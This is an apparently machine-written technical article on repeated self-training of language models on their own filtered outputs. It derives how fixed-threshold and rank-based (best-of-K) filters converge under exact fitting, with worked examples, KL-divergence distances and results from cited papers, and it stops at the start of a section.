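# Fixed-threshold and rank-based filters in repeated self-training on a model's own best outputs

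## The training loop and the two filters

Filtered self-training is a way of improving a generative model, usually a large language model, by training it on text it has produced itself. A developer has the model generate many answers to a set of prompts, scores every answer automatically, discards the low-scoring ones and trains the model on the rest. The retrained model then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats. The procedure is also called rejection sampling fine-tuning or success conditioning, among other names. In *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, Russo (2026) counts it as a core part of post-training, the work developers do on a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. Lambert's textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling* calls it "one of the most widely used yet least documented methods" in its field.

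The loop is attractive largely because good human-written solutions are expensive, whereas a program can often check a model's answer against a known result for almost nothing. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the loop to a model with 6 billion parameters, which reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. A fine-tuned model thirty times larger scored 73.0%. The loop can also arise unplanned. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, the user picks one to enlarge, and the enlarged pictures end up in a public dataset on which somebody may train the next image model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses that situation as repeated training on generated data that users have curated.

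The choice of filter determines where the training loop ends up. The developer can keep every answer that meets a fixed standard, or rank the current model's answers against each other and keep the best.

### One round

Language models generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt (a question or instruction) can give different answers, each called a sample. A round consists of sampling from the current model, filtering the samples and training on those kept. The model at the start of round t is p_t, so p_0 is the starting model. The probability that p_t answers a prompt x with the text y is p_t(y | x).

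The developer draws several samples from p_t for each prompt. A reward function r then assigns each answer a number r(x, y), higher for better answers. The reward function may be a short program that compares the final result with a known solution and returns 1 or 0, or it may be a reward model, a second neural network trained on human judgements to predict how people would rate a text. The filter keeps some of the scored answers and drops the rest. The developer then fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, chosen dataset, here the kept answers, so that similar answers become more probable. The fine-tuned model is p_(t+1), and the next round samples from it.

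(Some developers stop after the scoring and simply give the user the highest-scoring answer. Lambert separates that practice from rejection sampling because it leaves the model itself unchanged.)

We make two simplifying assumptions about the scores, which we drop in later sections. The first is that r is deterministic, so the same answer always gets the same score. In many tasks, a second attempt at the same action or a second judgement of the same text can turn a pass into a fail, which makes the verdict a noisy label. This matters in *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), a recent application of the loop that describes an extra selection step to guard against fine-tuning on lucky guesses.

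The other simplification is to assume that the score r measures exactly what the designers want. In practice r is usually a proxy reward, a score that may differ from what they want. Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling*, used the best reward model they could find for machine translation, and still found that repeating the sentence sometimes raised a translation's score.

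### A fixed standard and a moving one

Both filters are forms of conditioning, which in probability theory means discarding the cases that fail some test and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. For example, a fair die shows each face with probability 1/6, but if we condition on the roll being even, 2, 4 and 6 each have probability 1/3. Rescaling multiplies every remaining probability by the same factor, so if one remaining outcome was twice as likely as another before, it still is afterwards.

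The formulas below concern a single prompt, so they omit x. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023) do the same in *RAFT*, assuming that the model is powerful enough to do its best on each prompt independently of the others. Let f_t be the distribution of the answers that pass the filter in round t.

A fixed-threshold filter keeps every sample whose reward is at or above a score τ, and τ stays the same in all rounds:

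f_t(y) = p_t(y) / Z_t if r(y) ≥ τ, and 0 otherwise.

The outputs with r(y) ≥ τ form the pass set. The pass rate Z_t is the probability that p_t produces a member of that set, and dividing by Z_t rescales the filtered distribution. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) write the filter in essentially this form in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*. In the simplest case, a pass-or-fail check, the only scores are 0 and 1, so every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 gives the same filter, as Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) point out in *Beyond Human Data*. In the first round, p_t is the starting model, and f_0 is called the success-conditioned distribution, which is the starting model's distribution restricted to the pass set and rescaled.

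A rank-based filter keeps the best fraction q of the current round's samples, whatever their absolute scores. Stating it exactly takes the notion of a quantile, the value that cuts off a given share of a distribution. (If 90% of the candidates in an exam score below 71 points and 10% score 71 or more, then 71 marks off the top tenth.) Let c_t be the score that marks off the top fraction q of the samples from p_t. Then:

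f_t(y) = p_t(y) / q if r(y) > c_t, and 0 if r(y) < c_t.

When answers tie at the cutoff c_t, the filter keeps a random subset of them, just large enough to bring the total kept up to q.

The two formulas look alike, but only the cutoff c_t has a subscript, because it depends on the current model's output. The developer has to recompute c_t whenever the model changes, while the threshold τ stays fixed.

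The most common rank-based rule in practice is best-of-K, which draws K samples for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. With K = 10 it keeps a tenth of all samples, as a top-tenth filter does, but not exactly the same ones. For example, it keeps an answer of exactly median quality whenever the other nine are all worse, which happens about one time in 512.

Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each, and two of the prompts show how the filters differ. The answers to one score 0.9, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, and the answers to the other score 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.6. A fixed threshold of 0.7 keeps two answers to the first prompt and none to the second. Best-of-4 keeps the top answer to each, which scores 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second. A fixed threshold can therefore leave a hard prompt without any training data, a drawback that Gulcehre and colleagues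 mention. Ranking always keeps an answer, even when the best one available is poor.

Published methods use both kinds of filter. STaR (Zelikman et al.) uses a pass-or-fail filter that keeps only reasoning that ends in the correct answer. ReST-EM (Singh et al.) applies a pass-or-fail check to many sampled solutions of mathematics and programming problems. RAFT (Dong et al.) uses best-of-K selection followed by fine-tuning. ReST (Gulcehre et al.) fine-tunes several times on one batch of samples and raises the threshold at each step (0.7, then 0.8, up to 0.99 in the longest run), so it doesn't fit either definition neatly. *EvolveSearch* (2025) combines both filters in its training recipe for a web-search agent, first dropping every attempt below a fixed reward and later ranking the rest by the number of tool calls.

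### Exact fitting

The filter determines f_t, the distribution of the kept samples. The model produced by fine-tuning on samples from f_t also depends on the number of samples, model size and the details of training. The derivations in the next sections ignore these factors and assume exact fitting, which means that the next model's distribution p_(t+1) equals f_t.

There is a good reason to start from this assumption, because it describes what the training objective aims at. Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability that the model gives to the kept answers. For any candidate model p, that average splits into two parts:

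Σ f_t(y) ln p(y) = Σ f_t(y) ln f_t(y) − Σ f_t(y) ln( f_t(y) / p(y) )

The first sum on the right does not contain p, so training cannot change it. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible p is therefore f_t, and a sufficiently flexible model with unlimited samples would reach it. Gulcehre and colleagues describe their fine-tuning step, in the limit of infinite data, as minimizing a KL divergence of this kind.

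The exact-fitting update assumes unlimited samples, which nobody has. Liu and colleagues derive this update and then argue that it conflicts with experience, because it makes a single round look far more effective than real rounds are. Their objection is fair, and a later section covers small samples and imperfect fitting. The idealization is still worth presenting first because it separates the filter's effect from the effect of fitting.

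STaR and ReST-EM fine-tune the original model on the newest data in every round, whereas RAFT continues from the latest version. Under exact fitting, both approaches produce f_t. In real training, the results can differ. Singh and colleagues report that restarting from the base model gave similar results on the original task and much better transfer to other tasks.

### Where the loop can go

Under exact fitting, each round only deletes some answers and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so an answer with probability zero under p_0 stays at zero in every later round. The best the loop can reach is therefore the argmax set, the outputs with the highest reward among those the starting model can produce. This set excludes any better answers that the starting model cannot produce.

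A fixed point is a distribution that another round of filtering and exact fitting leaves unchanged, just as squaring leaves 1 unchanged. Once the loop reaches a fixed point, further rounds only use up computing time. To understand a filter's long-run behavior, it is mostly enough to know its fixed points and how many rounds the loop takes to reach or approach one of them.

The remaining quantity is the distance travelled, for which the usual measure is again a KL divergence, this time between the trained model and the starting model:

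KL(p_t ‖ p_0) = Σ p_t(y) ln( p_t(y) / p_0(y) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. If the starting model answers "yes" and "no" equally often and the trained model always answers "yes", the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the starting model instead answers "yes" only once in a thousand tries, the divergence is ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. The divergence is thus large when training makes rare outputs common. Dong and colleagues offer it as an optional penalty on the reward, to keep the model from overfitting to the score.

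### A running example

One small example will serve for both filters. There is a single prompt, say a sentence to translate, and the starting model gives four kinds of answer to it:

| Score of the answer | Share of the starting model's samples |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% |

Each kind may include many different texts. All texts of one kind have the same score, so neither filter can distinguish between them. The argmax set consists of the answers that score 1.0, which the starting model produces once in a thousand tries.

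The fixed threshold is τ = 0.7, and the rank-based filter keeps the top tenth of samples (q = 0.1). These settings are deliberately close. Of the starting model's samples, 11% reach the threshold, so the two filters keep almost the same amount of data in the first round. After that round, the developer samples from a model that has already learned from its better answers. The threshold stays at 0.7, while the rank-based filter keeps the top tenth of the new model's samples.

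Research on models that learn repeatedly from their own successes can give a newcomer opposite impressions of whether rounds after the first add any selection. In the idealized update that Liu and colleagues write down, every answer clears the threshold after one round. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, prove that success conditioning, repeated over many rounds, converges to the best behaviour within the starting model's range.

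## What a fixed threshold converges to

If fitting is exact and the score is deterministic, a fixed-threshold filter changes the model only in the first round, because any answer that passes the filter once will pass it in every later round.

### Why one round is enough

Let A be the pass set, and let Z_0 = p_0(A) be the starting model's pass rate. We assume for now that Z_0 > 0.

In the first round, the filter deletes every answer outside A and divides the probabilities of the rest by p_0(A). Exact fitting makes the next model equal to the result, which is the success-conditioned distribution:

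p_1(y) = p_0(y) / p_0(A) if y is in A, and 0 otherwise.

In the second round, the developer samples from p_1, which produces nothing outside A. Summing over the members of A gives its pass rate:

Z_1 = Σ p_0(y) / p_0(A) = p_0(A) / p_0(A) = 1.

Every sample passes, so the filter deletes nothing, and dividing by 1 leaves every probability as it was. Hence p_2 = p_1. The third round starts from the same distribution as the second and ends the same way, and so does every round after it. (Noisy labels break the argument at Z_1 = 1, as a later section explains.)

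In the running example, the starting model passes 11% of the time, so the first round divides the share of each passing kind by 0.11:

| Score of the answer | Starting model | After round 1 | After any later round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 89% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 0.9 | 0.9% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The average score rises from about 0.36 to 0.81 in the first round and then stays there.

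A result by Russo leads to the same conclusion in another way. Russo measures how much the chance of success depends on what the model chooses with the action-influence, which is the variance of the success probability across choices, divided by the square of its mean. Russo proves that, for a single choice, success conditioning improves the success rate by exactly this proportion. If we treat a whole answer as one choice, the success probability is 1 inside A and 0 outside, and the influence in the running example is 0.89/0.11, or about 8.1. The pass rate therefore grows by 8.1 times its original 11%, to 100%. In the second round, every answer the model can give succeeds, so the variance and the improvement are both zero.

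### The fixed points

The fixed points of the fixed-threshold filter are exactly the distributions that give all their probability to members of A. The filter has nothing to delete from such a distribution, so it leaves the distribution unchanged. If the pass rate is strictly between 0 and 1, the filter changes the distribution by deleting the failing answers.

There are usually a great many of them. In the running example, a model that always returns the same 0.8 answer is a fixed point. A model that returns only answers scoring 1.0 is another, and so is any mixture of the two. The filter treats all passing answers alike, so it cannot favor one of these models over another, and the starting model alone decides which one the loop reaches. For any two passing answers y and z that the starting model can produce,

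p_1(y) / p_1(z) = p_0(y) / p_0(z).

Answers scoring 0.8 were a hundred times as common as answers scoring 1.0 before training, and the ratio will be the same after a thousand rounds.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the score means. The filter discards useful information if 1.0 marks a better translation than 0.8. But if the score only records that a proof is valid, all passing answers are equally right, and there is a good case for keeping the starting model's variety. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025) make that case in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, where they propose the success-conditioned distribution as the ideal target for training on problems that a program can check.

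They also show that one common form of reinforcement learning has nearly the same target. If training maximizes the pass rate minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, the best distribution is proportional to p_0(y) exp(r(y)/β), where r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. This distribution approaches the success-conditioned distribution as β shrinks to zero. At a starting pass rate of 11% and β = 0.1, failing answers keep only about 0.04% of the probability. When β is exactly zero, however, every distribution on A has a perfect pass rate, so the objective no longer favors the one that keeps the starting model's proportions.

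Kruszewski and colleagues tested how much variety survives real training on theorems in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. Training with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method, raised the success rate of a single attempt from 55.3% to 70.0% but lowered the share of theorems the model proved at least once in 256 attempts from 86.5% to 81.0%. Training toward the success-conditioned distribution instead, using the same direction of KL divergence that fine-tuning minimizes, gave a share of 88.0%. The difference from 86.5% is small, so it is safer to conclude that this training preserved variety than that it added any.

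### The distance travelled

The distance from the starting model follows directly from the formula for p_1. Every passing answer becomes more probable by the same factor, 1/p_0(A), so the logarithm in the KL divergence is the same for every term:

KL(p_1 ‖ p_0) = Σ p_1(y) ln( p_1(y) / p_0(y) ) = Σ p_1(y) ln( 1 / p_0(A) ) = ln( 1 / p_0(A) ).

The last step holds because the probabilities p_1(y) sum to one. In the running example the distance is ln(1/0.11), or about 2.2 nats. It stays the same in every later round because p_t equals p_1 from the first round on.

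No distribution confined to A lies closer to the starting model. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), which studies how to make a model's output always satisfy a requirement, derives both the formula above and an identity that explains why. For any distribution p confined to A,

KL(p ‖ p_0) = KL(p ‖ p_1) + ln( 1 / p_0(A) ).

The first term on the right is never negative, and it is zero only if p = p_1. A model that is certain to pass must therefore move at least ln(1/p_0(A)), and the filter moves it by exactly that amount. If a developer wanted only the answers that score 1.0, in their original proportions, the total distance would be ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats. Of this, 2.2 nats would move the model into the pass set, and the other 4.7 would concentrate it on the answers that score 1.0.

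The developer can choose the distance in advance by choosing τ. A threshold of 0.85 admits 1% of the starting model's answers and moves the model 4.6 nats. A threshold of 0.95 admits only the answers scoring 1.0, so a fixed-threshold filter can reach the argmax set in a single round. To do this, the developer must know roughly where the top score lies and be willing to discard 999 of every 1,000 samples.

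With many prompts, the formula applies to each one separately. A prompt the model solves half the time contributes 0.69 nats, and one it solves once in a hundred tries contributes 4.6, so most of the movement can come from the hard prompts.

### The expectation-maximization reading

Singh and colleagues derive ReST-EM, their pass-or-fail version of the loop, from expectation-maximization (EM). This is a general statistical method for raising a probability that is hard to maximize directly, and it explains the "EM" in the name. Here the probability is the pass rate, and the method works with its logarithm:

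ln p(A) = ln Σ p(y) r(y), where r(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

The sum runs over every text that the model could write, which is far too many to list. EM therefore works with a lower bound on ln p(A). The bound involves a second distribution q, which we can think of as the training data:

L(p, q) = Σ q(y) ln( r(y) p(y) / q(y) ) ≤ ln p(A).

The inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality). If q gives any probability to a failing answer, the sum contains the logarithm of zero and the bound is minus infinity. A useful q therefore gives probability only to answers in A. For those answers r(y) = 1, so L(p, q) = −KL(q ‖ p).

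Each round then consists of two steps.

The reweighting step keeps the model fixed at p_t and chooses the q that maximizes the bound. By the identity in the last subsection, with p_t in place of the starting model, the best q is p_t restricted to A and renormalized, which is f_t, the distribution of the kept samples. The bound then equals the log pass rate, ln Z_t. The developer carries out this step by sampling and filtering.

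The fitting step holds q fixed at f_t and maximizes the bound over the model p. This is equivalent to minimizing KL(f_t ‖ p), the objective of fine-tuning on the kept answers.

The bound L can never fall, because each step maximizes it over one of its two arguments with the other held fixed, and can always leave that argument unchanged. The pass rate cannot fall either. After the reweighting step the bound equals ln Z_t, the fitting step cannot lower it, and the new log pass rate ln Z_(t+1) is at least as high as the bound. This guarantee holds even if the model is too small to reproduce f_t exactly, provided that the fitting step finds the best fit available to the model and has unlimited samples.

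With exact fitting, the bound reaches its maximum in the first round. If p_1 equals f_0, then KL(f_0 ‖ p_1) is zero and so is the bound. The logarithm of a probability cannot exceed zero, so no later round can improve on it. In the running example, the bound is ln 0.11, or about −2.2, after the first reweighting step, and 0 after the first fitting step. A real fitting step falls short of f_t and leaves room for improvement in later rounds, which is consistent with the gains that Singh and colleagues measured after the first round on mathematics problems.

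### Weighting by the score instead

EM does not usually finish in one round, even with exact fitting. It does so here because the reward is 0 or 1. The derivation by Singh and colleagues also allows graded rewards, where the training procedure keeps every sample and weights it by its score. Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SIFR*, work out what happens when a developer repeats that procedure with exact fitting. After k rounds,

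p_k(y) is proportional to r(y)^k p_0(y).

If every reward is 0 or 1, then r(y)^k equals r(y) for every k ≥ 1, so the distribution again stops changing after one round. With graded rewards, each round multiplies the ratio between two answers by the ratio of their scores. In the running example, answers scoring 1.0 gain on answers scoring 0.8 by a factor of 1.25 per round. They start out a hundred times rarer but become the most common kind of answer after 21 rounds.

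Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021) prove in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* that a method of this kind reaches the best achievable behavior. They assume that training can set every probability freely, which serves the same purpose as assuming exact fitting. Liao and colleagues regard the concentration as a fault because the image generators they study collapse under it. Both results concern weighting, and neither carries over to a filter that compares the same graded scores with a fixed τ. If scores of 0.8 and 1.0 both pass, the filter treats them the same, and repeating it cannot separate them.

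### Thresholds that are too high or too low

The proof assumed that p_0(A) is above zero. If the starting model cannot produce a passing answer, the formula for p_1 divides zero by zero, and in practice the developer ends the round with an empty training set. Theoretical work tends to exclude this case by assumption. Liu and colleagues argue that a language model can in principle give some probability to any reasonable text, including a correct solution. Russo assumes that success is always possible, though it may be arbitrarily rare.

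With a limited number of samples, though, a threshold the model rarely passes often has the same effect as one it can never pass. In the running example with a threshold of 0.95, the starting model passes once in a thousand tries, so a developer who draws 32 samples has a 97% chance of keeping none. Singh and colleagues drew 32 solutions per problem in each round for MATH, a collection of competition mathematics with 7,500 training problems. They had at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of them, so roughly a third of the problems provided no correct solutions to train on.

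One remedy is to show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. STaR does this for problems the model fails to solve. Singh and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and found many more solutions that reached the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. The hint also changes the sampling distribution, so training no longer produces p_0 restricted to the pass set.

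At the other extreme, every answer of the starting model passes. Then p_0(A) = 1, the filter deletes nothing, and the distance travelled is ln 1 = 0. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025), which restricts models to one standard way of splitting text into tokens, interprets the logarithm of 1/Z, with Z as the pass rate, as the value of knowing the restriction in advance. That value is zero for a model that already satisfies the restriction. Easy prompts come close to this case. If the model already passes 95% of the time, the whole loop moves it by about 0.05 nats on that prompt, and the developer has still paid for all the sampling and training.

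## What keeping the top fraction converges to

A rank-based filter discards the same share of samples every round, however good the model has become. If the model fits the kept samples exactly and the scores are deterministic, the selection therefore compounds and stops only when all the answers the model can give have the same score.

### How the rounds compound

Suppose for now that no two answers tie. Let the position u(y) of an answer y be the share of the starting model's samples that score higher than y. Positions range from close to 0 for the best answers to close to 1 for the worst. A share q of the starting model's samples have positions below q, so a tenth of them have positions below 0.1.

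In the first round, the filter keeps the answers with positions below q, and exact fitting makes all of them more probable by the same factor, 1/q. If q is a tenth, the best tenth of the new model's samples is the best tenth of the starting model's best tenth, or its best hundredth. After t rounds,

p_t(y) = p_0(y) / q^t if u(y) < q^t, and 0 otherwise.

So t rounds of keeping the top q have the same result as a single selection of the top q^t from the starting model.

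As with the fixed threshold, the distance travelled is the logarithm of the factor that all the surviving answers share:

KL(p_t ‖ p_0) = ln( 1/q^t ) = t ln(1/q).

A fixed-threshold filter covers its whole distance in the first round. A top-tenth filter moves the model another 2.3 nats in every round.

The extra rounds reduce the number of samples needed. With a top-tenth filter, each round requires ten samples per kept answer, so three rounds require 30. Selecting the best thousandth directly from the starting model requires 1,000. The reduction depends on the model learning between rounds to produce good answers more often, which is part of the assumption of exact fitting.

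### The same result for best-of-K

Best-of-K has no sharp cutoff, so the argument changes slightly. Let F(y) = 1 − u(y) be the share of the starting model's samples that score lower than y. The best of K samples scores lower than y only if all K of them do, which happens with probability F(y)^K. After one round with exact fitting, F(y)^K is therefore the share of the new model's samples that score lower than y. Each further round raises that share to the power K again, so after t rounds it is F(y)^n, with n = K^t.

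Running t rounds of best-of-K selection is equivalent to a single round of best-of-K^t selection from the starting model. Similarly, in a knockout tournament where the better player always wins, if eight groups of eight players each send their winner to a final, the champion is the best of all 64.

For the distance, note that y is the best of n samples if one of them is y and the other n − 1 score lower. With n ways to choose which sample is y, and with each single answer rare enough that repeats hardly matter,

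p_t(y) = n F(y)^(n−1) p_0(y).

The KL divergence is the trained model's average of ln( n F^(n−1) ), which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln F. That average is the integral of n x^(n−1) ln x from 0 to 1, or −1/n. Hence

KL(p_t ‖ p_0) = ln n − (n − 1)/n, with n = K^t.

With K = 8, one round moves the model about 1.2 nats. Two rounds are equivalent to best-of-64 and move it 3.2 nats in total, and three are equivalent to best-of-512 and move it 5.2 nats. A filter that keeps the top eighth moves the model 6.2 nats in three rounds, because it keeps only the top 1/512 of answers, while best-of-512 still keeps some slightly worse ones.

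The average reward grows more slowly than the distance. Dong and colleagues note that if all scores lie within a range of width B, best-of-K can raise the average by at most B √(ln K / 2). Going from 8 samples to 16 raises this ceiling by only 15%, which they give as a reason to repeat the selection. Under exact fitting, two rounds of best-of-8 use the same 16 samples per prompt as one round of best-of-16 but are equivalent to best-of-64, which has a ceiling 41% higher than that of a single round of best-of-8.

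### The running example

Three rounds of keeping the top tenth change the running example as follows:

| | Starting model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers scoring 0.3 | 89% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers scoring 0.8 | 10% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Answers scoring 0.9 | 0.9% | 9% | 90% | 0% |
| Answers scoring 1.0 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Average score | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
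| Distance in nats | 0 | 2.2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |

In the first round, the answers scoring 0.9 and 1.0 make up only 1% of the samples, so the rank-based filter fills the remaining 9% with randomly chosen answers scoring 0.8. The result is almost the same as with the fixed threshold of 0.7. The fixed-threshold filter then stops, while the rank-based filter multiplies the share of the best answers by ten in each of the next two rounds.

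Best-of-10 keeps the same amount of data, but some lower-scoring answers get through in every round. The chance that ten samples all score 0.3 is 0.89^10, so 31% of the answers still score 0.3 after the first round. After t rounds, the share of answers scoring 1.0 is 1 − 0.999^n, where n = 10^t is the number of draws. This gives about 1%, 9.5% and 63% in the first three rounds and 99.995% in the fourth. The share never reaches exactly 100%, because there is always some chance that every sample in a group scores below 1.0.

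### How many rounds it takes

Let m be the probability that the starting model gives an answer in the argmax set. A top-q filter multiplies this probability by 1/q in each round until nothing else is left, so it finishes in the first round t for which q^t ≤ m. That is

t = ln(1/m) / ln(1/q), rounded up.

The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically as the best answers become rarer. If they initially make up a fraction m = 0.001 of the model's outputs, keeping the top tenth takes three rounds to converge and keeping the top half takes ten. If they are a thousand times rarer still, keeping the top tenth takes six.

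That growth still matters for long texts, because a fine-grained reward model may give its highest score to only one text. Suppose the best answer is 128 tokens long (words or parts of words), and the starting model gives each correct next token a probability of one half. The whole answer then has probability 2^(−128). Keeping the top eighth multiplies that probability by eight each round, so the loop would need 43 rounds for it to reach 1. It would also need an unlimited supply of samples so that the answer appears in the first round.

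Once the model answers only from the argmax set, its distance from the starting model is ln(1/m), and further rounds do not increase it. The formulas t ln(1/q) and ln n − (n − 1)/n grow without limit, so they eventually overstate this distance. Both assume that no answers tie, but all answers in the argmax set have the same score.

### Ties and fixed points

The filter chooses at random among answers that tie at the cutoff, so two answers with the same score keep their relative frequencies unless the filter removes both. At the end of the loop, the model's distribution is p_0(y)/m on the argmax set and zero elsewhere. This is the success-conditioned distribution for a threshold at the top score.

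A distribution is a fixed point of the rank-based filter exactly when all its probability lies on one score. If every answer has the same score, the filter selects at random, which leaves the distribution unchanged. If there are at least two scores, let a < 1 be the probability of the highest one. The filter raises that probability to a/q or 1, whichever is smaller, so the distribution is not a fixed point.

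A model that gives answers scoring 0.8 and 1.0 can stop changing under a threshold of 0.7, but not under ranking. A model that can only give answers scoring 0.3 also stays the same under ranking, because there is nothing better to select. But a loop that starts from p_0 cannot get stuck at a low score, because the filter never removes the best answers while worse ones remain.

The argument requires a highest score that the starting model reaches with positive probability. Any language model with a length limit meets this condition because it can produce only finitely many texts. If the scores approached a limit without reaching it, there would be better outputs to select in every round, and the distance would grow by ln(1/q) per round indefinitely.

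### Pass-or-fail scores

When the reward is deterministic and either 0 or 1, the argmax set is the pass set, so both filters converge to the same success-conditioned distribution, though they reach it differently.

Let a be the starting pass rate and q the fraction of answers kept. If a is at least q, the rank-based filter keeps only passing answers and finishes in one round, like the fixed-threshold filter. When a is above q, it also discards some correct answers. On a prompt the model solves 60% of the time, a filter that keeps the top tenth discards five of every six correct answers. If a is below q, the filter keeps all the passing answers and fills the rest of its quota with failures.

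For example, if a model starts with a pass rate of 2%, a top-tenth filter selects a first training set in which 20% of the answers are correct. The pass rate rises to 20% after that round and to 100% after the next. With best-of-10, it rises to 18% after the first round, 87% after the second and nearly 100% after the third. A fixed-threshold filter reaches 100% in one round because it keeps only the correct answers.

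Ranking and fixed-threshold methods therefore converge to nearly the same result when the check has two outcomes and never errs. The difference comes from graded scores, and a developer can remove it by turning those scores into a pass-or-fail check.

### When the selection is noisy

People choosing among several outputs do not always pick the one with the highest score. Ferbach and colleagues, whose users choose one of four pictures, assume that a user who sees K samples picks sample i with probability

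e^(r(y_i)) / ( e^(r(y_1)) + … + e^(r(y_K)) ).

When choosing between two pictures, the user picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time if the scores differ by 1 and 99.3% of the time if they differ by 5. The model then trains only on the chosen pictures.

They prove that the average of e^r rises by an amount tied to its variance. Write E_t and Var_t for the mean and variance over the samples of p_t, and r* for the highest score within the starting model's reach. Then

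E_(t+1)[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*).

For one group of K samples, the proof shows that picking by the noisy rule instead of at random raises the expected value of e^r by the sum of the squared differences in e^r between all pairs, divided by K times the group's total e^r. This gain is zero if all samples score the same and grows as their scores differ more.

The bound also gives the limit. The average of e^r can never exceed e^(r*), so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and so do the variances. The variance must therefore shrink to zero. While the average is still below the maximum it cannot do so, because the probability of a nearly optimal answer never falls below its starting value. The average therefore climbs all the way to e^(r*). (Ferbach and colleagues state this result for e^r rather than r, but the average of r cannot fall either, since the update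 multiplies each answer's probability by a factor that grows with its score.)

A further theorem shows that if the starting model has a positive probability of scoring exactly r*, its whole distribution converges to p_0 restricted to the argmax set and rescaled. Exact ranking has the same limit. Noise slows convergence, which takes infinitely many rounds because the noisy rule always leaves the worse answers some probability.

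More samples per choice do not remove the noise. As K grows, the chosen answer's distribution approaches p_t(y) e^(r(y)), rescaled to sum to one, and after t rounds

p_t(y) is proportional to p_0(y) e^(t r(y)).

This distribution also maximizes the average reward minus a KL penalty of weight β = 1/t for moving away from the starting model. Each round of selection thus corresponds to a weaker penalty. Ferbach and colleagues call the connection surprising because training on chosen samples never explicitly uses the reward function or a penalty.

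In this limit, the running example changes slowly. The ratio of answers scoring 1.0 to answers scoring 0.8 grows by a factor of e^0.2, or about 1.22, per round, and answers scoring 1.0 become the most common kind only after 24 rounds. A top-tenth filter took three rounds to remove all other answers.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the loop on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and cats. They trained an image generator on its 50,000 training images. In each round they generated 50,000 new pictures, selected 2,500 by the noisy rule and retrained the generator on those. A separate classifier that labels 92% of test images correctly provided the scores.

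In one experiment, the reward was five times the classifier's probability that the picture shows an airplane. Within ten rounds the generator produced almost nothing but airplanes, as the theory predicts. In another, the reward was 15 times the classifier's confidence in its best guess. The average reward again rose steadily, but some classes grew at the expense of others, although the reward did not specify a class. The classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others, and repeated selection amplified the difference. Mixing real photographs into each round's training data kept the classes roughly balanced, and the reward rose for a while before levelling off.

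The reward made the airplane result almost inevitable. The confidence result is more informative because it came from a score that a developer might well choose as a neutral measure of quality. Three independent runs gave similar curves, though all used the same generator and the same small dataset.

### A guarantee without exact fitting

All these limits assume that the model can reproduce the kept samples exactly. Akimoto and Ollivier (2013), in *Objective Improvement in Information-Geometric Optimization*, prove a weaker guarantee that holds for models that cannot. They study a family of search methods that sample candidates from a probability distribution, keep the best ones and refit the distribution to them. Their methods minimize a function, so their result appears here restated for maximization.

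The cutoff c_t is the score that marks off the top fraction q of the model's samples. If the developer keeps that fraction and chooses the available model that fits it best, the cutoff never falls from one round to the next. The theorem requires unlimited samples and a unique best fit, but it holds however small the set of available models is.

The proof resembles the expectation-maximization argument for fixed thresholds. Leaving ties aside, let S be the set of answers the filter keeps in round t, so that p_t(S) = q. The new model p_(t+1) is the one closest to the kept distribution f_t in KL divergence. By Jensen's inequality,

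ln( p_(t+1)(S) / q ) ≥ Σ f_t(y) ln( p_(t+1)(y) / p_t(y) ) = KL(f_t ‖ p_t) − KL(f_t ‖ p_(t+1)) ≥ 0.

The last step holds because the old model p_t was among the candidates for the fit, so the best fit cannot be worse than p_t. Samples from the new model therefore fall in S with probability at least q. Since every output in S scores at or above the old cutoff, the new model's cutoff is at least as high.

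Under ranking, the set S changes each round because the score needed to belong to it rises, whereas a fixed threshold would keep S the same. In the running example, the lowest score the filter keeps is 0.8 in the first round, 0.9 in the second and 1.0 in the third.

Akimoto and Ollivier show that the cutoff still never falls if the developer fits the next model to a mixture of the kept samples and unfiltered samples from the current model. This holds for any proportions, as long as the mixture includes some kept samples.

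The theorem allows the cutoff to stay where it is, either because the model has stopped changing or because many answers share the cutoff score. A model with too little flexibility may therefore stall far below the argmax set. The theorem also allows the average reward to fall. For example, refitting might raise the share of answers above the old cutoff from 10% to 12% while making the other 88% much worse.

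### Only the order counts

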